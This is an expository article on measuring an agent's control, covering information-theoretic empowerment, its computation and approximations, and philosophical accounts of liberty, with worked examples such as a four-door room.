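# Measuring agency and control: empowerment, capability metrics and liberty

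## What would it mean to measure an agent's control?

Measures of agency and control quantify how much an agent can shape what happens. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Information theorists, who study signals and uncertainty, have measured control in bits. Economists have ranked sets of options by the freedom they offer. AI safety researchers have recently asked how likely a person would be to reach each of many goals while a machine acts alongside them. Philosophers have debated what freedom is for much longer, and some doubt that it comes in amounts that can be added up.

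Special cases show the appeal of one general measure. *Empowerment*, the 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv that began the information-theoretic line of work, lists the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. These have little in common except that more of each gives the agent more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in a 2013 survey also titled *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not, and most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open.

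A numerical measure of control would also have practical uses. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) name two worries about AI: that capable systems tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives, and that people may lose control through many small transfers, none of them remarkable alone. Noticing either requires a way to tell more power from less. Political comparisons also depend on measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), the claim that one society is freer than another is literally meaningful only if overall freedom has degrees that someone could gauge.

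A measure of an agent's control has to account for what the agent's actions bring about, which requires a model of the world. Simply counting the available actions works tolerably in some board games. In Othello, the player with more legal moves is better off, other things being equal. But as Klyubin and colleagues note, different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results on different occasions. For example, ten buttons wired to one bell give no more control over the bell than one button does.

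### The agent and its world

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent may not see the whole state. Its sensors give it an *observation*, which can guide its next action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, a *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states, and the *horizon* is the number of steps ahead at which the effects of actions count.

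A simple example is a person standing in a room with four doors, which lead to a kitchen, a library, a bedroom and a workshop. A label on each door names the room behind it. There are five states (the starting room and the four others) and four actions, one per door. The horizon is a single step. In the basic version, taking a door leads to the room on its label with probability 1. The person can see which room they end up in.

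Other agents fit into this picture in a slightly surprising way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues model a person and a robot who act at the same moment, so the next state depends on both. To get a table from the person's side alone, they average over what the robot does:

$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action, $a_r$ the robot's, and $\pi_r$ the robot's policy. Put a robot in the four-door room that blocks the library door on half of all occasions, at random. In the averaged table it looks exactly like a library door that sticks half the time.

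A measure of an agent's control depends on what counts as an observation, because that determines which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page is observed, but different results if the feeling of the moving hand is included. Their definition counts only what the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's control under this definition.

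The other choice is the horizon, or how many steps ahead to look. Over one step, the four rooms count equally. Over two, they may differ because the workshop opens onto the street and the library is a dead end. With longer horizons, we must also decide whether the agent may react along the way. An *open-loop* plan fixes all the actions in advance ("library door, then the window"), while a *closed-loop* plan lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen so far. Salge and colleagues report that most calculations of empowerment up to 2013 used open-loop plans, largely because they are much easier to compute.

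### Bits and noisy channels

The mathematics comes from telephony and telegraphy. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* described the fundamental problem of communication as reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. Later work applied this to agents by treating an action as the message, the world as the channel, and what the agent then observes as the received signal.

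*Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about a random quantity before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If the person in the four-door room picks each door a quarter of the time, the entropy of the choice is 2 bits, matching the two yes-or-no questions needed to find out which door they took. If they take the library door half the time and split the rest evenly among the other three doors, the entropy drops to about 1.79 bits. If they always take the library door, it is zero, because their choice is already known.

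*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that knowing one quantity gives about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. Suppose a light switch has bad wiring, so that one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what the switch position calls for. Someone sets the switch by tossing a coin, so its position has an entropy of 1 bit. A second person who sees only the lamp is left with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the position, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. An error rate of one in ten removes nearly half the information because the observer can't tell which times the lamp is wrong.

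That figure depends on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. If the switch is up nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to about 0.21 bits, and if nobody ever moves it, to zero. *Channel capacity* removes the dependence by taking the best case over all ways of using the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The best case for the bad switch is the even split, so its capacity is 0.53 bits whatever the household's habits are. A *channel* is the table of probabilities that links each input to each output, and a *noisy* channel is one where the same input can produce different outputs. Empowerment, the first measure discussed below, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to the later states it can observe.

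Mutual information is symmetric, so $X$ and $Y$ carry the same amount of information about each other. It can also be high where there is no control. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore build the channel from what happens when someone intervenes to set the input, rather than from observed correlations between inputs and outputs.

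The theory measures how well a receiver can tell messages apart, regardless of what they mean. This made it very useful to engineers, but it is much less clear whether it is suited to measuring control, since people usually want control for a purpose.

### Two concepts of liberty, or one with three blanks

In political philosophy, Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), a lecture given at Oxford, distinguishes negative from positive liberty. *Negative liberty* is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by other people. Someone who can't jump ten feet in the air is unable to do so, but not unfree in this sense. *Positive liberty* concerns who or what is in charge of a person's choices, and begins from "the wish on the part of the individual to be his own master". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who turns left at a fork and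 right at a crossroads, with no one blocking any road. The driver is a smoker desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes, but would rather be rid of the craving and knows that the detour will probably mean missing a train to an appointment they care about. The driver has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty, because the craving determines the route.

Berlin doubted that liberty could be measured precisely. In a long note to the lecture, Berlin says the extent of a person's negative liberty depends on how many possibilities are open, how hard each is to realise, how much each matters in that person's plan of life, how far deliberate human acts open or close them, and what value the surrounding society puts on them. Berlin thought that possibilities can't be counted like apples, so any count will be impressionistic, and that there may be no single scale. But Berlin still thought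 rough comparisons were possible, and that one could give good reasons for judging the average subject of the King of Sweden a good deal freer than the average citizen of Romania. Rough comparison seems a reasonable standard to aim for, and anyone who proposes a number that leaves out one of the five considerations should at least explain why.

Some liberals would have no use for a measure of total liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls among those who use "more liberty" as shorthand for a better list of particular liberties (speech, movement, religion and so on), chosen for the sake of other values.

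Gerald MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, objected to dividing freedom into two concepts. MacCallum argued that every intelligible claim about an agent's freedom has the same form: *x* is free from *y* to do or become *z*, where *x* is an agent, *y* is a constraint or barrier, and *z* is an action or a condition. Speakers often leave out parts that are clear from context. "Free beer" is beer that people are free from the ordinary rules of the market to drink without paying. "Freedom from hunger" leaves *z* unstated, but it means that people are free from certain economic and political barriers to get enough food. It doesn't just mean not being hungry, since someone on a hunger strike is hungry but isn't the kind of victim Roosevelt had in mind in his speeches. If this is right, "freedom from" and "freedom to" refer to two parts of every case of freedom, so they can't be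 two kinds of freedom.

On this account, people who disagree about freedom really disagree about what may go in the blanks. Those who call the smoker free take the agent to be the whole person, cravings included, and count only roadblocks and laws as barriers. For those who call him unfree, the agent is the part that reflects and plans, the craving is a barrier, and what matters is whether that agent can catch the train. MacCallum doesn't say which of them is right. The analysis does show how much is left out when we simply call someone free, since a man can be free from legal restrictions to raise a family and still be too poor to do it.

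This is useful for measurement because a number for freedom means little until we specify whose freedom it is, which barriers reduce it, and which outcomes it covers. It also exposes a gap in the loop. The table $P(s' \mid s, a)$ includes the agent's actions and their outcomes, but barriers appear only as low probabilities, with no record of who or what put them there. Formal work on freedom often has the same gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many social choice theorists write as if freedom related only two things, and either equate it with ability or stay agnostic about constraints.

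### Four changes to the room

Berlin described a life without choices as a life in which someone has blocked all but one door. In the four-door room, we can make less drastic changes, one at a time.

Suppose the library door is bolted. A modeller has to decide whether pushing on it counts as an action. If it does, the person can still produce four distinct results, by entering one of the three other rooms or staying put. The example here doesn't count it as an action, which leaves three. Perhaps the measure of control should fall by the same amount whichever door is bolted, or perhaps by more if the person wanted to enter the library. It might also matter whether a landlord bolted the door or the wood swelled in the rain and jammed it.

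Now suppose the bolt is gone, but each handle jams half the time, leaving the person where they started. The person could still reach any room but can't be sure of reaching the one they choose. It isn't obvious whether they have more control than someone with only two doors, both of which always open.

Suppose someone repairs the handles but shuffles the labels, so that each label names a room behind a different door. The doors behave exactly as before, but a person who wants the library and trusts the labels will walk into the wrong room every time. Given a day to explore, they would work out the pattern, so the right number for their control may depend on what they know and how long they have to learn.

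In the last case, everything is in order and the person goes into the library every day. They may love books, or may never have thought of trying another door. They may dread what is behind the other three, or have a relative who spent years persuading them that no other room was worth entering. The doors and the person's behaviour are the same in all these cases.

A measure of an agent's control might track how many different results its actions can bring about and how dependably, regardless of what it wants, as empowerment does. It might instead track how well the agent can achieve its goals, which requires a list of possible goals and some account of how the agent would pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that goals are central to measures of attainment but absent from empowerment, the information-theoretic measure.

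A measure of control might instead track whether the agent's aims are its own, which is close to what Berlin meant by positive liberty. This is the hardest to represent in the loop. The transition probabilities describe the doors, and a policy can describe which door the person would take for each goal they might have, but neither describes how the person came to want the library.

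## How does empowerment measure control?

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. The 2005 definition by Klyubin and colleagues applies this to an agent that takes $n$ actions in a row and then checks its sensors once:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the actions, and $O_n$ is the sensor reading right after the last action. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to whole sequences of actions. In the four-door room with $n = 1$, that includes always taking the library door, choosing each door with equal probability, and any other set of probabilities for the four doors.

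The formula takes the maximum because empowerment measures what the agent could do. If someone goes into the library every day, the mutual information between door and room is zero, even though the other three doors still work. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the procedure to removing whatever decides the agent's actions and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

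Empowerment depends on what an agent can sense as well as what it can do. In the doctoral thesis *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), Philippe Capdepuy splits the route from action to sensor reading into a motor channel (from the action to the state of the world) and a sensor channel (from the world to the reading), and proves that the capacity of the whole route can't exceed the capacity of either channel. So eyes add nothing to the empowerment of an animal that lives in total darkness, unless it can make a flash that its eyes detect. Klyubin and colleagues point out that the eyes then add to its empowerment whether or not the flash is of any use to it.

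Empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same sensor reading, and also when the reading is random and unrelated to the action. Capdepuy notes that in both cases, no way of behaving is more likely than any other to produce a particular reading.

### The four-door room in bits

The mutual information is easier to calculate if we start from the uncertainty about the result instead: $I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$.

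In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result, so the second term is zero. That leaves $H(O)$, which is largest when every reachable result is equally likely. The agent can achieve this by selecting one action for each result and choosing among those actions with equal probability. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. With four open doors, that is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and with three it is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits.

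Now suppose each door leads to the intended room with probability 0.7 and to each of the other three with probability 0.1. Whichever door the person takes, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(O \mid A) = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.360 + 0.997 = 1.357 \text{ bits.}$$

$H(O)$ is at most 2 bits, which it reaches when the person picks each door equally often. The empowerment is therefore $2 - 1.357 = 0.643$ bits. A person who gets the room they want 70% of the time has less than a third of the 2 bits they would have with reliable doors.

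The same method settles the other changes to the room, at least as far as empowerment goes:

| State of the room | Empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| All four doors open | 2 |
| Library door bolted, pushing on it doesn't count as an action | 1.585 |
| Library door bolted, pushing on it counts as an action | 2 |
| Labels shuffled, doors otherwise unchanged | 2 |
| Every handle jams half the time | 1 |
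| Each door leads to the intended room with probability 0.7 | 0.643 |

Oddly, if pushing on a bolted door counts as an action, the bolt does not reduce empowerment, because "still in the first room" replaces "in the library" as the fourth possible result. If the person could already choose to stay put, the bolt would lower empowerment from $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits to 2. Empowerment also does not depend on which door is bolted or whether a landlord bolted it.

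With the jamming handles, the room the person ends up in identifies the door they chose half the time. Otherwise they are still in the first room, which gives no information about the door. Half of 2 bits is 1 bit, the same score as for someone with two doors that always open. It is also higher than the 0.643 bits above, even though the person with jamming handles gets where they want only 50% of the time and the other person does so 70% of the time. The score is higher because a jam is an obvious failure, whereas ending up in the wrong room gives an observer misleading evidence about which door the person chose. Bits measure how well the results identify the actions, which can differ from how often a person succeeds.

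### The experiments of 2005

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that could guide an animal or robot in the absence of more specific guidance. Evolution gives sparse feedback, mostly through death, and they suggested that organisms might do well to seek states with many options. In two papers, they tested how the measure behaves in small simulated worlds.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, reports the grid and maze experiments. An agent on an endless square grid can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it senses its own position. It can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps, wherever it starts. For five steps that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. Further experiments add a box to the grid and vary whether the agent can push the box and whether it can sense the box's position.

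A box that won't move gets in the way, so empowerment drops slightly near it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. Sensing the box makes no difference, since its position never changes. If the agent can both push and sense the box, empowerment next to it rises as high as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable outcomes, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. When the agent can push the box but can't sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though the agent moves the box in the same way.

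In a 10 × 10 maze, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. This relationship may not hold everywhere. Adding a predator to the maze would leave average distances unchanged, but empowerment would reflect the danger, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect and its empowerment is therefore zero.

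The experiments in the other paper changed the agent's body. A source at the centre of a grid gave off a signal that weakened with distance, and simulated mutation and selection produced sensors for an agent that could move one cell at a time. Each sensor could sample up to 20 nearby points and reported which one had the strongest signal. Sensors were scored on four-step empowerment, minus a tiny penalty for each sampling point. At the source, the best sensors gave 4.322 bits, or $\log_2 20$, the maximum for a sensor with 20 readings, although the agent could reach 41 cells. At the farthest of the six places tested, 20 cells along and 20 up, the best was 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven readings. The design also changed with distance, from sensors that detected the agent's displacement near the source to ones that detected only its direction far away.

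With a fixed 16-reading sensor and an evolving set of possible moves, agents at the three nearer places reached the sensor's ceiling of 4 bits. Agents at the other three again got 2.807 bits, because they couldn't travel far enough in four moves to change the direction of the signal much. With longer jumps allowed, agents at all six places reached 4 bits.

These experiments are decent evidence that a single formula, with no adjustment, can identify features of a world that a designer would otherwise have to specify by hand. They give no evidence that living things follow the formula. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues still described the biological claims as hypotheses that lacked a conclusive argument.

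### Choices that change the number

Computing empowerment requires choosing a horizon. With a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a cell with walls one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. In the 2005 grid world, a box six cells away has no effect on five-step empowerment. A very long horizon can also hide differences between places. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps an agent can get from any cell of the maze to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. An agent that could sense every action it had ever taken would also score the same everywhere, because it could tell all its action sequences apart. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing and all-powerful beings see no structure in the world.

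The level of detail in the description matters in much the same way. If two of the four rooms are lit and two are dark, and the person notices only whether the room is lit, their empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. If they notice the room and also which hand they used on the handle, there are eight results and it rises to 3 bits. The formula doesn't determine which description is right. The problem is worse when positions vary continuously, because an agent with perfect sensors could distinguish infinitely many results. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) chooses which components of the state the agent senses and adds noise to the sensor, which keeps the capacity finite. The score then depends partly on the amount of noise.

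Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its starting point. In an example from Capdepuy's thesis, an agent on a line of three cells can step left, step right or stay, and a step into the wall leaves it in place. If it knows which end it is at, its actions have two possible results, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, its empowerment is only 0.58 bits, because each action now has two possible results. The shuffled labels are a more extreme case. The doors themselves support 2 bits, but for a newcomer who considers all 24 arrangements of the labels equally likely, every label leads to each room with probability one quarter, and empowerment computed from these probabilities is zero. The 2 bits measure the control available in the room, while the zero measures what the newcomer can do there on the first morning. Klyubin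 and colleagues' 2008 paper covers both by letting the measure depend on a *context*, meaning whatever information the agent has before it acts, and more context never lowers the average score.

### Plans that can react

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all $n$ actions in advance and observes only the result. It therefore leaves out control that depends on observing between actions. For example, suppose a lamp has an even chance of coming on at the first step, and pressing a button at the second step reverses it. An agent that must decide in advance whether to press has zero two-step empowerment, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off either way. If the agent could see the lamp before deciding, it could choose the final state.

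Mutual information is no longer a reliable measure of an agent's influence once the agent reacts to what it sees. For example, a person might have a dummy switch in place of the button, while the lamp is set at random at each step. If the person sets the switch at the second step to match what the lamp did at the first, the switch settings and lamp readings share 1 bit of mutual information. They share it because the lamp influenced the person, even though the person has no effect on the lamp.

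*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback, removes this part. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give it in this form:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means "from step 1 to step $i$". Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the present reading, beyond what earlier readings gave. For the dummy switch, both terms are zero. Directed information never exceeds the mutual information between the two sequences, and the difference equals the information that flows the other way, from readings to later actions. Abel and colleagues use a generalised form of that reverse flow to define an agent's *plasticity*, or how far its observations shape what it does.

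Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy can produce, including policies that react to observations. Capdepuy's thesis linked it to Massey's work. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that covers the whole sequence of states, and show that it is never smaller than the 2005 figure. This holds because a fixed plan is a policy that doesn't depend on observations, directed and mutual information are equal for such plans, and the final state is part of the sequence. The lamp with the working button now scores 1 bit.

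The two versions differ in what they observe as well as in how the agent may act, so a higher closed-loop score doesn't always mean that reacting gave the agent more control over the final outcome. For example, even someone who pressed the working button blindly would leave 1 bit of evidence in the *pair* of lamp readings, because a change between them shows that they pressed.

Empowerment scores can differ depending on whether the calculation uses plans fixed in advance (open-loop) or plans that react to what happens along the way (closed-loop). Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that the difference would be small in most scenarios, but *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) describes one where it is large. In the paper's simulation, a robot stands on a narrow bridge, three steps long, with a cramped strip of land at one end and open ground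 at the other. Wind sometimes pushes the robot to a random neighbouring cell, and if it falls in the water its empowerment drops to zero permanently. Open-loop empowerment dips in the middle of the bridge because many fixed plans end in the water, so a robot that always moves towards higher empowerment never crosses. Closed-loop empowerment allows for plans that correct for the wind, so it rises steadily across the bridge and leads the robot towards the open ground. The two scores are identical without wind, and the gap widens as the wind gets stronger.

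Their closed-loop quantity is the mutual information between the final reading and everything before it, including actions and intermediate readings, rather than directed information. As they acknowledge, it therefore includes the effects of noise that the agent only observes. Suppose a lamp is set on or off at random at the first step and then stays that way, and the person can't touch it. The first reading predicts the second perfectly, so this formula gives the person 1 bit, while directed information gives zero. The bridge result is still good evidence that considering only fixed plans understates control in noisy environments, but the size of the gap reflects predictability as well as control.

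### Potential and effective empowerment

Everything so far concerns what an agent could do. Capdepuy's thesis distinguishes this potential from the actual information flow, which is the amount of information the agent sends by behaving as it does. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) credits the thesis with this distinction and calls the two quantities *potential* and *effective* empowerment.

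Their definitions replace sequences of actions with *skills*. A skill $z$ is a reactive way of behaving, such as "take the north trail and go round any fallen trees", and a policy $\pi$ says what the agent does under each skill. Someone draws a skill at random, with equal chances, and the agent follows it from the starting state $s_0$. Effective empowerment is the information that the skill gives about a later state $S_+$:

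$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^{\pi}(Z;\, S_+ \mid s_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

The later state comes from a random time step rather than a fixed one. The process stops at each step with probability $1 - \gamma$, so the discount factor $\gamma$ sets the horizon, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ the average wait is 19 steps. Effective empowerment depends on the starting state and a set of skills, while potential empowerment depends on the state alone. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same fact in their setting, where the directed information that a person's real behaviour generates can't exceed that person's empowerment.

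Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks high potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, since every trail is open from the top. An agent that starts at the summit and maximises effective empowerment walks down, taking a different trail for each skill, and ends at the bottom, where its potential empowerment is lower. Using options and keeping them can therefore require opposite behaviour, so advice to "maximise empowerment" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

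The 2005 paper left some room for this confusion. It says that the probabilities that achieve the maximum can be read as those an agent should follow to send the most information to its sensor. That is true, but in the four-door room it would mean choosing a door at random every morning. Salge and colleagues, and later Tiomkin and colleagues, state explicitly that these trial actions exist only inside the calculation. An agent guided by empowerment picks the next state with the highest score and never carries out the trial sequences.

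The mix-up also affects how to read published results. According to Ji and colleagues, many studies train simulated robots to learn distinguishable skills, and some refer to empowerment, but their methods optimise only effective empowerment, usually from one fixed starting state. They found no earlier method that maximised potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous worlds. The success of skill learning is therefore much stronger evidence that agents can learn to exercise many options than that seeking out states with many options is a good way to behave.

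For people, the error can go in either direction. A month of records from the four-door room would show the library-goer using one door, an actual information flow of zero, and the die-roller using all four, a flow of 2 bits. Both have a potential empowerment of 2 bits. If someone bolted the three doors the library-goer never uses, the library-goer's potential empowerment would fall to zero, but their records for the next month would look the same. An observer would have to try the other doors or know how they work to notice the change.

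## How is empowerment computed?

When all the doors in the four-door room are equally reliable, picking each one equally often maximises the mutual information, by symmetry. Most worlds have no such symmetry, so we have to search for the action probabilities that maximise it. For small worlds with known transition probabilities, an exact method can do this to any desired accuracy. Large, continuous or unknown worlds require approximations. Some of these err in only one direction, so they still give an upper or lower bound on empowerment, while others can be too high or too low.

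### The exact method

The standard exact method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It needs the full table $p(o \mid a)$, the chance of each observation after each action from the state in question. It starts by giving all actions equal probability and then repeats two steps. The first step measures how distinctive each action's results are:

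$$d(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{p(o)}, \qquad p(o) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(o \mid a)$$

The second step shifts probability towards the actions with distinctive results:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,2^{d(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,2^{d(b)}}$$

The average of $d(a)$, weighted by the current probabilities, is the mutual information at that stage.

Suppose an agent has three actions and two possible outcomes. The first action always gives the first outcome, the second always gives the second, and the third gives either with equal probability. If the agent chooses the three actions with equal probability, each outcome occurs half the time. The first two actions therefore each have $d = \log_2(1/0.5) = 1$, while the third has $d = 0$. The update doubles the weights of the first two actions, leaves the third unchanged, and then rescales all three to sum to 1.

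| Updates | First action | Second action | Coin toss | Information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |

The information approaches 1 bit but never reaches it, so the user has to decide when to stop. The capacity lies between the weighted average and the largest $d(a)$, so the estimate is off by at most the difference between the two. In the example, the largest $d(a)$ is 1 throughout, so after three updates the error is at most 0.059 bits.

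Skipping the updates and treating all actions as equally likely can badly underestimate empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. Equal probabilities give about 0.08 bits, but the agent can choose freely between two results, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Longer plans make the problem worse. In another of the paper's examples, an agent next to a dead end in a small world has five-step empowerment equivalent to two distinct results. Equal probabilities over its 32 possible plans give the equivalent of only 1.14 results, because most of the plans finish in the dead end.

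The horizon largely determines how much computation the exact method needs. Open-loop empowerment treats each sequence of actions as a separate input, so an agent with $k$ actions has $k^n$ inputs over $n$ steps. The 2005 grid agent has five actions, so over five steps it has 3,125 sequences, which lead to 61 cells. Over ten steps, nearly 9.8 million sequences lead to 221 cells, and over fifteen, about 30.5 billion lead to 481.

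Computing empowerment remains manageable when the horizon is short. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for every state of a simulated taxi world with 500 states and six actions, which gives 216 possible action sequences per state. The values they plot range from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. Empowerment is higher near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger is in the car, because the taxi can do things there that it can't do elsewhere.

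### Counting a sample of the results

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results the agent's actions can produce. On a plain grid, a program can count these with little computation by keeping a list of the cells reached so far and extending it one step at a time. This saves much less computation when the agent can rebuild its surroundings, because the list must then include the state of those surroundings as well as the agent's position.

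*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) studies empowerment in a block world inspired by Minecraft. The agent has twelve actions, including picking up and placing blocks, and looks 15 steps ahead, which allows about 15 quadrillion sequences of actions. The program tries 1,000 of these at random in an exact simulation and counts the different places where the agent ends up.

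This count includes only results that can be reached and may miss some of them, so the estimate never exceeds the true value. If a fraction $p$ of all sequences leads to some result, the chance of finding it in $m$ tries is $1-(1-p)^m$. With 1,000 tries, the chance is almost 100% for a result that one sequence in 100 produces, 63% for one in 1,000, and about 1% for one in 100,000. If two places have equal empowerment, the estimate can therefore be lower for the one where some results need a precise series of moves.

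The paper describes this as an advantage for an agent that uses the estimate to choose where to go, because results that can be reached by many routes are harder to lose. But it is a bias when the estimate is used to measure control, since a prisoner with one elaborate escape route would score the same as a prisoner with none.

Counting results fails in noisy worlds. If a lamp turns on and off at random, the count includes both results as if the agent controlled them. Another shortcut, *impoverished empowerment*, keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most and treats each as a single action for building longer plans.

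### Continuous worlds

When forces and positions vary continuously, there are infinitely many actions and results. As *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) notes, there is no known capacity for continuous channels in general, only for a few special cases. In the most useful special case, the result is a multiple of the action plus Gaussian noise, meaning random error that follows a bell curve:

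$$O = gA + \text{noise}, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g^2 P}{N}\right)$$

Here $g$ is how strongly the action moves the result, $P$ is a limit on the average squared size of the action (its *power*), and $N$ is the variance of the noise. If $g^2P$ is 15 times $N$, the capacity is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 16 = 2$ bits, the same as for four reliable doors. Halving the typical size of the noise raises the capacity to 2.97 bits. The limit on power is also a choice, and Salge and colleagues say the only reason to limit the action's squared size is to make the problem solvable. A capacity calculated with this formula therefore means little unless the modeller also states $P$ and $N$.

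A robot has many motors, and its state has many components. The linear-Gaussian method makes small changes to each action around a baseline, usually doing nothing, and records how the final state responds in a matrix of derivatives. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into independent directions, each of which behaves like the simple channel above with its own gain $\rho_i$. All that remains is to divide the total power among the directions:

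$$P_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \mu - \frac{N}{\rho_i^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is whatever level makes the shares add up to $P$. Engineers call this *water-filling*. Imagine pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor, where $N/\rho_i^2$ is the height of the floor in each direction and $\mu$ is the water level. Suppose two directions have floors at 1 and 4, and the total power is 5. The water settles at level 5, so the directions get 4 and 1 units and contribute about 1.16 and 0.16 bits. If the total power is only 2, the water reaches level 3, the second direction stays dry, and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

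This method avoids listing action sequences, so long horizons require far less computation, but it needs a model whose derivatives the program can calculate. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) shows that the result depends on how sensitive the final state is to the actions. This links empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, the standard measure of how quickly nearby trajectories separate. The link probably helps explain why empowerment-seeking controllers tend to balance pendulums upright, where a small push has a large effect later.

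The approximation holds only for small actions. If a robot is a centimetre from a wall, the derivatives can imply that it would move straight through, which overstates its control. They can also miss an option that opens up only after a big push, which understates its control. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) tries to avoid this problem by training a neural network on camera images to find an internal description of the world in which action sequences map linearly to final states. Water-filling is then done in that description, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well the network has learned it.

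Jung and colleagues avoid the linear approximation by adapting the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Their agent has a finite set of actions and starts without a model of how its environment works. It records what follows each action and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state as a bell curve. For each action sequence, the program draws random final states from this prediction and averages over them, whereas the exact algorithm sums over every outcome. The algorithm's updates are otherwise unchanged.

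The program has to compare each sequence's samples with every other sequence's prediction, so the number of comparisons per update grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions and 100 samples per sequence, each update takes about 1.6 million comparisons for three-step sequences and nearly a billion for five-step sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes Blahut-Arimoto with random sampling as too slow for robots that must act in real time.

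A second source of error is how the program predicts several steps ahead. It passes only the centre of each prediction on to the next step and discards the spread, so it tends to understate the uncertainty. Jung and colleagues consider the error negligible over their horizons, typically three or five steps. Over longer horizons, the results of different actions would look easier to tell apart than they are, so the empowerment estimates would tend to be too high.

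### A controller that probes around its own plan

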